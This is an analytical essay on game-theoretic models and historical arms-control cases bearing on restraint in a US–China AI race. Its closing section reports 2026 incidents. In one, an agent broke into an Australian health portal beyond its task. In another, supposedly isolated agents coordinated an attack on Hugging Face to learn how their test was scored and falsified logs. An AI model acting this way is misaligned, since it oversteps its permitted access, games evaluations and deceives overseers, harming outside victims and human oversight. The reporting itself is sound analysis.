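A state that wants mutual restraint can try to raise its rival's p. Promises are a poor way to do this, since a state that planned to cheat would make the same ones. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) studies costly signals. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He uses this result to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's policy at the end of the Cold War.

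The worked example shows this in simplified form if both states will race unless one convinces the other that it will restrain. A state that puts L at 3 would go from −2 to 3 by convincing its rival, so it would give up as much as 5 to do so. A state that puts L at 1 would race once its rival had stopped, going from 0 to 4, so it would give up as much as 4. Only the first state would therefore make a gesture that meant giving up 4.5, such as shutting down a large cluster of chips for months. Both would make a gesture that meant giving up 1, so it would not show which kind of state was making it.

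The range of gestures that can credibly reassure a rival narrows as the loss the sender fears (L) gets smaller. At L = 2.1, the honest state would give up at most 4.1 to make a gesture, so almost no gesture is both credible and worth making.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. There had been little empirical work on how states build trust. Participants in a laboratory do not risk their country's security, though, so the experiments are better evidence of the logic of signals than of how often governments would send them.

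### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that states have mostly armed without agreed limits. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because states could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. In their model, one state can arm, and the other can respond by arming too or by going to war. The first state can also open itself to monitoring. A deal is possible only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating and doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information than keep the deal.

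The repeated example shows both requirements when L is 0 and d is 0.8. If cheating goes unpunished for four periods, it yields about 3.4 per period, compared with 3 for restraint, so no agreement holds. Mutual inspections that cut the delay to two periods lower the yield from cheating to about 2.4, which makes the agreement stable. But the inspectors may also learn how the rival trains its models or where its data centres are weakest. If this raises the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 7, cheating yields about 3.2 and the agreement fails again.

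Coe and Vaynman find that some deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. The severity of the trade-off between transparency and security depends on what inspectors are looking for and what is near it. Warships are easier to monitor than cyber weapons because they are large and easy to tell from their civilian counterparts. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few big plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspections are also more dangerous for a secretive state, which has more to hide besides the forbidden weapons.

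Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

AI looks like a hard case for arms control. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are deeply entangled and often work identically. Inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. Inspection methods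 that reveal fewer secrets would also help.

### Models of AI races

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let teams choose how cautious to be, rather than only whether to restrain themselves or race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

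If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them and μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ, because cutting corners then gives a team less advantage relative to skill.

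The surprising result concerns information. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every case shown, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public and enmity (e) is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners does a lot to help a team win,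 as the last row shows.

This does not show that inspections are dangerous, because the teams have no agreement to check. They learn how strong their rivals are, not whether a rival has kept its word. An agreement on AI might therefore work best with inspections that confirm both sides are keeping to a limit on training without revealing whose models are stronger. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

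Later work suggests that information is dangerous only in some cases. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which reduces the risk. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on how close it shows the race to be.

The size of the gap between rivals matters in other models as well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The paper contrasts this with races between highly hostile rivals.

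In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which an AI leader would share some discoveries and the follower would stay out of the race for the most dangerous ones. They model it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up pursuing them and received help with civilian nuclear power.

Paying the follower would not work as well as sharing technology with it. A follower that received one large payment could keep the money and race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the follower to threaten it, and the follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the bargain. When the rewards of winning are high, the gap between the two must be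 neither too small nor too large. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, but it requires the leader to keep its rival close enough to be a threat, which may be hard to defend in domestic politics.

Two recent models examine how rival companies respond to each other over time, and both papers suggest the results might also apply to the United States and China. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster appears when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and it grows with the excess. At low risk, the only equilibrium is racing. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can catch up) are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is.

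The last result is more hopeful than the worked example, in which mutual racing is an equilibrium at every L, because a leader in this model can reduce the danger by pausing alone. In the example, one racer is enough to create all the danger. Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm that conceals its newest models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

In the other model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), trust is each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a "crazy type" that never stops. Stopping is permanent. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection of a rival's stop can prevent an early stop, because a firm then loses little by waiting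 for its rival to stop first. Even faster detection makes an early stop possible again, because a firm that stops can count on a quick response.

Real people may race more than these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants often chose unsafe development in every version of the game, even when the maximum private risk was 0.9. The stakes were far lower than in an actual AI race, but the result is consistent with Jervis's view that the fear of falling behind is central to the problem.

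### Should a leader race?

The strongest proponents of racing are thinking of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs their case before arguing against it. They assume that AGI is feasible soon, that a state with sole control of it could dominate all others, that a country's safety depends on which state that is, and that someone else is racing or will be. They can add that reaching AGI earlier would bring cures and economic growth sooner, and that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could also become decisive.

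This view makes AI a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by defining a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures their rivalry. A state that slows down for safety therefore becomes less secure. But this formula favors racing by assumption, because it has no term for a disaster that would hit both sides and so effectively sets L at 0.

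Opponents of racing dispute each of the numbers. *Against racing to AGI* lists several separate ways a race could end in catastrophe, including a takeover by AI systems, misuse by the winner and a preventive war by a state that fears losing. All of them raise L. The prize may also be smaller than it looks. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because it could not test the attack and the rival could use decoys and move its forces. The winner therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

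The opponents add that p is not fixed, since a state's own conduct influences whether its rival races. They concede that racing may be right if the rival is certain to race, which is also true in the worked example. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with models of the race and then adds cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

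Proponents of racing have a better argument if the danger depends on who wins. Suppose a government expects the danger to bring it a loss of 1 if it races alone, 3 if both race and 5 if only its rival does. Counting these losses, it gets 4 from racing alone, which it prefers to mutual restraint. Against a racer, it gets −2 by racing and −5 by restraining. Racing is therefore better whatever its rival does, even though the danger is large. But the other government may believe the same about itself. Both would then race to reduce the danger, and at least one would be wrong about which side was more dangerous.

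Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that does not depend on winning. She argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that competitive speed already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also relies on rivals being open while they race, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will increase secrecy. On present evidence, Brundage's argument is stronger.

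### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players. With more, p becomes the chance that all the others show restraint. If a state has five potential rivals and each will show restraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent, which is enough at L = 3 but not at L = 2.5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of those could have competed at the frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed.

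The models also treat each state as a single actor with stable aims. Jervis warned that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere promise may not outlast the leader who made it. But New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's argument that uncertainty from new leadership or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. A single value of p cannot represent both effects of political change.

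The most serious omission for AI is a win that ends the game. Repetition supports restraint only if the victim of cheating can still respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can arm only modestly in any one period, so that its rival has time to react. Let w be the chance that a secret AI programme achieves permanent dominance before the other side notices. The condition for restraint in the repeated example then changes from dᵏ ≥ 1/2 to

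(1 − w)dᵏ ≥ 1/2

If w is above 1/2, even perfectly patient states will cheat when L is 0.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long an agreement between rivals can last as compute grows. In its example plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that time runs out faster when the two are closely matched. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make the agreement last longer.

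## Historical cases of restraint between rivals

Game models can help identify what restraint would depend on, but we need history to find out whether rivals have practised it. Downs and colleagues warn that governments choose which agreements to sign, so the treaties on record are not a fair sample of those that were possible. Suppose two rivals consider ten agreements, four of which require only what both would do anyway. If they sign only those four, they will comply perfectly, and nobody will learn how they would have behaved under the other six.

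One way to reduce this selection problem is to ask which existing or planned activities each government gave up. The order of events also matters, because trust could have helped bring about an agreement only if it existed beforehand.

### The Concert of Europe

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers of Europe tried for some years to manage their disputes together. *From Balance to Concert* (Jervis, 1985) compares this arrangement with two later attempts. All three followed a major war against a state that had tried to dominate the others. The first lasted until 1854, though in its strongest form only until 1822. The others, in 1919–20 and 1945–46, barely began.

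The victors of 1815 were strongly interdependent. They dreaded another long war and believed that wars and revolutions caused each other, so a king who humiliated a neighbour risked a revolt that could spread to his own country. They were also fairly content with the peace, which they had written themselves, and its terms were mild enough for France to tolerate. Their shared understanding was less complete, because Britain feared revolution less than the eastern monarchies did and suspected that armed interventions against it were often a cover for national ambition.

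The powers in the Concert of Europe changed their conduct in ways that required them to give something up. They largely stopped stirring up revolutions in unfriendly countries, which had been a common tactic. When Britain, France and Russia worked together to make Turkey grant Greece independence, they promised in writing not to seek territory or exclusive influence. The powers also expected one another to discuss major changes at conferences, though Britain often refused to attend. The Concert made deception harder by bringing the powers into frequent contact, and its norms gradually acquired a moral value of their own.

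Jervis thinks membership also reduced how much trust each state needed. A state that held back and was cheated could expect the other powers to help it, or at least not to make its position worse. This protection requires more than two major powers, and he suggests that its absence after 1945 helped end cooperation quickly. An agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness unless other countries could penalize cheating.

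Jervis's comparison is more informative than a study of 1815 alone because it includes later failures. After 1815 France was still whole and potentially dangerous, so the victors had a reason to stay together. After 1945 the Allies divided Germany, which removed much of that reason. The years after 1918 fit this explanation less well, because Germany remained whole and the coalition still broke up. Jervis attributes this partly to the United States and Russia withdrawing for domestic reasons, which his theory does not cover.

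Even the first concert weakened as memories of the war faded. Each government remembered its own sacrifices better than those of the others, and a generation that had not fought Napoleon came to power. The political scientist Dan Lindley notes that scholars still disagree about whether the Concert promoted peace. The historian W. N. Medlicott thought peace had kept the Concert going, not the other way round. Jervis accepts part of this but replies that states can all want peace and still frighten each other into war.

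### The 1963 test ban

Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout across borders, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had spent years trying to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections inside the Soviet Union were needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. They therefore excluded underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

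Before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union both feared fallout and war, so they already had interdependence and some shared understanding. They had little trust, since the Soviet Union had broken an informal pause in testing only two years earlier. The treaty did not require much trust, because each government could use its own instruments to detect violations.

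The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty dealt with radioactive pollution far better than with the arms race. Its signatories stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout. But they kept testing underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after 1963. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

It is hard to say how much the shared fear of war contributed. In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis, Weil (2011) weighs the possibility that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned from events against explanations based on the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China and domestic politics. These influences were all present at the same time, and there is no comparable case with only one of them that would show its separate effect.

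### Missile defence and the idea of stability

By the late 1960s both superpowers were working on interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. Many American strategists argued that such defences would make both countries less safe. Each side deterred an attack by being able to retaliate, so a defence that weakened one side's retaliation would push that side to build more missiles and might tempt either side to strike first in a crisis. The argument isn't obvious, and at a summit in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defences save lives. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two small defensive sites and, after an amendment in 1974, to one.

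Adler attributes this change to the spread of ideas. American experts first had to win political support for arms control at home, and their understanding then shaped policy and spread abroad. Nobody had experience of a war between two nuclear powers, so officials had to rely on theories and models of how one might start. This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that rivals can come to share a view of a danger before disaster happens. Expert agreement was probably not enough, though. Adler and Haas (1992) write in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* that cooperation may depend on how far states put their power behind the practices that experts promote.

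Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, agreed with Jervis that no overall regime governed the superpowers' security relationship, but he found regimes in parts of it. He examined five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, control over them, their spread to other states, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. The two governments had learned more in some areas than in others. If AI follows the same pattern, Washington and Beijing might reach an understanding on accidents long before they reach one on how capable their systems should be.

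A recent challenge to the shared-ideas account comes from the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I), signed at the end of the Cold War. Its preamble refers to strengthening "strategic stability", which the American government presented as a common principle. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the two sides held competing versions of the idea and used them to advance competing agendas. Common wording is therefore poor evidence of shared understanding, because two governments can sign the same text for different reasons. This does not refute Adler's account of the 1972 treaty.

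The ABM Treaty kept missile defences small on both sides. Its companion, the interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had already begun to fit its missiles with several warheads each, the Soviet Union followed, and the total number of warheads rose steeply. Even the limit on defences may have required fairly little restraint. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's judgement that the defences would not have changed the strategic balance in practice and would mostly have wasted money. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after missile defence had begun to look more useful.

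The agreement clearly created the procedure for settling doubts. The treaty text in *Arms Control Discourse* assigned a joint commission to consider ambiguous conduct and let each side volunteer information to reassure the other. Jervis reported in 1985 that most analysts thought the commission had handled a number of potentially disruptive issues well. Sometimes one side stopped or changed an activity, and sometimes it persuaded the other that the activity was allowed. A few critics believed that the Soviet Union used the commission to aid its deceptions. The commission did not stop the Soviet Union from building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet government admitted in 1989 was a violation.

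### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but has no verification system. President Nixon had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so the convention did not cause the American decision to give them up. British analysts thought biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beyond that of the hydrogen bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the great powers saw biological weapons as a poor state's weapon of mass destruction, so a ban also protected their lead. The signatories did not believe anyone could verify the ban, but they signed because a violation would not critically threaten them.

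The Biological Weapons Convention involved little interdependence and needed little trust. After joining it, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. There is hardly any sign that the convention restrained either superpower in its first two decades, since the United States had ended its programme before the convention and the Soviet Union expanded its own afterwards.

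Rivals might agree just as easily to an unverified promise about AI if it covered only uses that neither military valued. A limit on training would be harder to agree on without verification, because each side would worry a great deal that the other was secretly violating it.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required much more, banning all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The main systems were the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a report by the American research organisation CNA. Both sides had already deployed these modern weapons. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each side's inspectors had checked the other's work on site.

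Trust had begun to improve before the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, believed that security between the superpowers could only be "mutual", according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. Jervis thought each great power must hold almost exactly this belief. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987, while the United States continued its own, and he allowed American scientists with seismic equipment near Soviet test sites. These steps were costly signals of the kind Kydd studies. The treaty's inspections then gave each side direct evidence of how the other behaved.

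The Soviet economy was also in trouble, and the American missiles that arrived in Europe from 1983 gave Moscow something to bargain for. Both countries could still hit the same targets with long-range missiles, bombers or sea-launched weapons. The treaty remained in force for almost three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile.

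### The Montreal Protocol

Also in 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in Haas's ozone example. Most of the conditions in regime theory were present. The harm affected everyone, and scientists largely agreed on the cause, although the strongest evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole arrived only around the time of signing and shortly afterwards. Industry also expected to find replacements. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, announced its support for international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes.

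Some of the cuts would have happened anyway, since the United States had banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. But governments later tightened the limits several times, and production of the main gases eventually nearly ended. The agreement itself created incentives to join. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 they also ran a fund that helped poorer countries pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards.

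The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. The other members could afford to take years to detect the violation because illegal production didn't threaten their security. Military rivals can't count on having that much time, and no state had depended on CFCs for its security. The protocol therefore supports the claim that shared science and compensation can produce deep cooperation, but it is weak evidence that they would do so for a technology that determines which states are stronger.

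### Have great powers given up a weapon they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues are sceptical of the security cases. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, and their list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century contains none. Of the technologies that were restricted, nuclear weapons could replace biological ones, and missile defences worked badly. The paper also discusses the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit. The superpowers had largely given up on weapons in space by then, and each could easily see what the other put there. The INF Treaty also fits the claim, because other missiles could serve the same purpose.

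Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the ABM Treaty as a limit on deployment, which is easier to monitor and reverse than development. But the treaty also banned both sides from developing or testing defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. A defender of the claim could reply that these systems were not yet powerful.

That reply has to rest on evidence from before the treaty, because if a ban itself counted as proof that a weapon was not much use, no treaty could refute the claim. British officials assessed biological weapons before the treaty, so their assessment qualifies. The Soviet case also supports the sceptics, because the Soviet Union evidently valued biological weapons more than Britain did and did not give them up. But the claim has so many qualifications that only a few technologies could have been counterexamples. It is good evidence that a verified limit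 on powerful AI would be unusual, but much weaker evidence that one is impossible.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find a stronger precedent in agreements that let a few powers keep a technology and deny it to everyone else, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Great powers like such agreements because they protect their lead. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state with nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. An AI agreement on this model would leave the United States and China free to race each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that limiting the technology to fewer actors would not be sufficient if the reward for building riskier systems never declined.

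They also argue that the superpowers could agree to limit their warheads in the START treaties because extra warheads added little once each side could retaliate after any attack. If more capable AI keeps bringing large advantages, Washington and Beijing will not have that reason to limit it.

How close rivals are when they negotiate may matter as much as the technology. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly expect limits on AI to be easiest before one country pulls far ahead. In several models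 of AI races, however, the danger is greatest when rivals are close.

### Helping a rival to be safe

Rivals can also cooperate on safety while they keep their weapons. An accident with a Russian or Chinese warhead, or the theft of one, could harm Americans, so the United States has an interest in how well other nuclear powers guard their arsenals. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied attempts by the United States to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including some that failed. According to Hatz's summary, Ding argues that how much they could share depended on the technology's complexity and on mutual trust. Sharing more complex technology requires scientists to work closely together, which risks revealing secrets about each side's weapons.

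American and Russian nuclear laboratories worked together on warhead safety and security from 1994 to 2005, and American and Chinese laboratories had an exchange from 1994 to 1999. The scientists limited the risk of revealing secrets by agreeing on security rules in advance and by sharing general techniques instead of particular designs. Despite the scientists' close cooperation, domestic politics ended the Chinese exchange in the year that a congressional investigation, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

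Experts had supported much of this work from the start. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines the role of a network of scientists and strategists in American-Russian programmes of the 1990s. Many of these programmes eventually faltered, which researchers have often blamed on high-level politics and changing national interests. Conditions for early progress with Russia were also favourable, because the Cold War had just ended and Moscow needed help. American and Chinese AI developers would start with less trust, and some useful safety methods may be inseparable from knowledge of how to build better models. Ding's argument suggests that they should begin with methods simple enough to explain without giving the other side access to a model.

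### What AI resembles

Analysts who look beyond treaties often compare AI with other technologies. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines four of them:

- **Nuclear technology** was dangerous and expensive to develop, and it depended on materials that inspectors could track. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.
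- **The Internet** raised few safety fears at first. The American government paid for much of the early work and then deliberately left the technical standards to private organisations, which once refused its request to make lawful surveillance easier.
- **Encryption** consists mostly of mathematics and software. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until the policy collapsed in the late 1990s. Determined users abroad obtained it anyway, and the weaker versions made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.
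- **Genetic engineering** had a fairly small community of researchers who agreed on the risks. In the 1970s they observed a voluntary pause on certain experiments until a conference at Asilomar in California, which five Soviet scientists attended, worked out rules for resuming. Rules on editing human embryos, where ethics divided a larger group, did not stop a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

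Vermeer concludes that the best model depends on how AI develops. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, arrangements like those for nuclear technology may suit it. If people can build dangerous systems cheaply on ordinary computers, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and would look to genetic engineering as a model. AI in 2024 had features of several cases, since its chips are physical but a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

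Vermeer's comparison of AI with earlier technologies is useful for identifying obstacles, but it does not test the conditions for agreement between rivals. He chose the technologies mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI. The conflict over encryption was largely between the US government and American companies and researchers, and the early Internet did not require rival states to restrain themselves. The pause in genetic engineering included scientists from both sides of the Cold War, but governments had much less at stake in those experiments than they now have in AI.

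Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the comparison. It has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than international institutions usually do. Software is harder to detect than uranium, and nuclear history has no exact equivalent to the release of a trained model that others can copy. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas everyone could see the destruction of Hiroshima.

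Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows which approaches failed. For example, Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. The early nuclear plans also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan shows that governments once took international control of a dangerous technology seriously, but they never tried it, so the plan is not evidence that such control would work.

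### What six cases can establish

The six main cases differ a good deal in what came first and in how much conduct changed.

| Case | Held beforehand | Grew out of the agreement | Conduct that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Fear of war and revolution; satisfaction with the peace | Fuller communication; norms with moral weight | Powers stopped promoting revolution abroad and renounced some gains |
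| Test ban | Fear of fallout and war | Little | Signatories moved their tests underground |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I | A partly shared idea of stability | A commission for settling doubts | Defences stayed small, but warheads multiplied |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Low military interest among Western powers | Little between the superpowers | Almost none: one programme had ended and the other grew |
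| INF Treaty | Soviet reassurance; something to trade on both sides | Direct evidence from inspections | Both sides destroyed a class of working missiles |
| Montreal Protocol | Mostly shared science; prospects of substitutes | Funding, tighter limits and wider membership | Production of the main gases almost stopped |

A single case can refute a claim that something is always necessary. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states will sign a ban that has no inspections, and the test ban shows that states with very little trust in each other can keep an agreement if they can verify compliance from a distance. We can't infer from these two cases how often either outcome occurs.

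Even if every successful case shared a condition, that would not prove the condition produces agreements, because the failed cases may have shared it too. For example, both superpowers had reason to fear nuclear war when the Baruch Plan failed. Hatz reports that the researchers she reviewed gave similar warnings that no one can know what would have happened otherwise, and that the nuclear age happened only once. The six cases are also not independent. Four involve the same two superpowers within 24 years, and negotiators in each could learn from the one before.

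Evidence from within a case can partly make up for the small number of cases. If a condition mattered, officials' papers from before the signing should show that they discussed it. For example, the British assessment of biological weapons is better evidence of why Britain accepted the ban than decades of British compliance would be.

The two deepest agreements in the table, the INF Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, both let the parties replace most of what they gave up. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the sceptics' reading of the other treaties. For AI, this suggests that governments would more readily accept limits on the most capable general systems if narrower, safer ones could provide most of the same military and economic benefits. Whether they could depends partly on the technology, and may change as it develops.

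## Trade, chip and incident data on interdependence

Before signing the test ban, the American and Soviet governments could both measure the fallout they wanted to stop. The United States and China have no comparable measure of what they risk from each other's AI. Discussions of their interdependence also often conflate shared exposure with mutual dependence in supply. Shared exposure means an AI accident or act of misuse in one country can harm the other. Mutual dependence in supply means each country needs chips, machines or minerals that the other can withhold. Shared exposure gives both governments a reason to want restraint in AI, while dependence in supply gives each a way to hurt the other, which can sustain a truce or help break it.

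### Agents that broke into outside systems

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from another health agency, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file.

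The direct harm was slight. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the OpenAI agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the Australian government health portal held no personal records. But TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's notice. OpenAI discovered the breach after 54 days, on 11 August, while reviewing old runs for misbehaviour. It took another 30 days to send the notice, which it said it spent checking the facts. Its email went to a public inbox for security tips, and the Prime Minister's office heard of the breach nine days later. The government's own systems had not detected the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would ask why.

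A hotline between governments could have shortened only the last nine days. A law requiring OpenAI to report immediately might have cut most of the 30 days before that, but neither would have helped while OpenAI was unaware.

The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. It took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the roughly 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The attackers' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

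So the victim had announced the attack four days before the developer knew whose agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to guess during those days whether the American government had ordered it. The agents had also falsified logs. Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University's security centre in Beijing, that a malfunction may look like a coordinated attack, and that governments have little time to find out which it was because AI systems act so fast.

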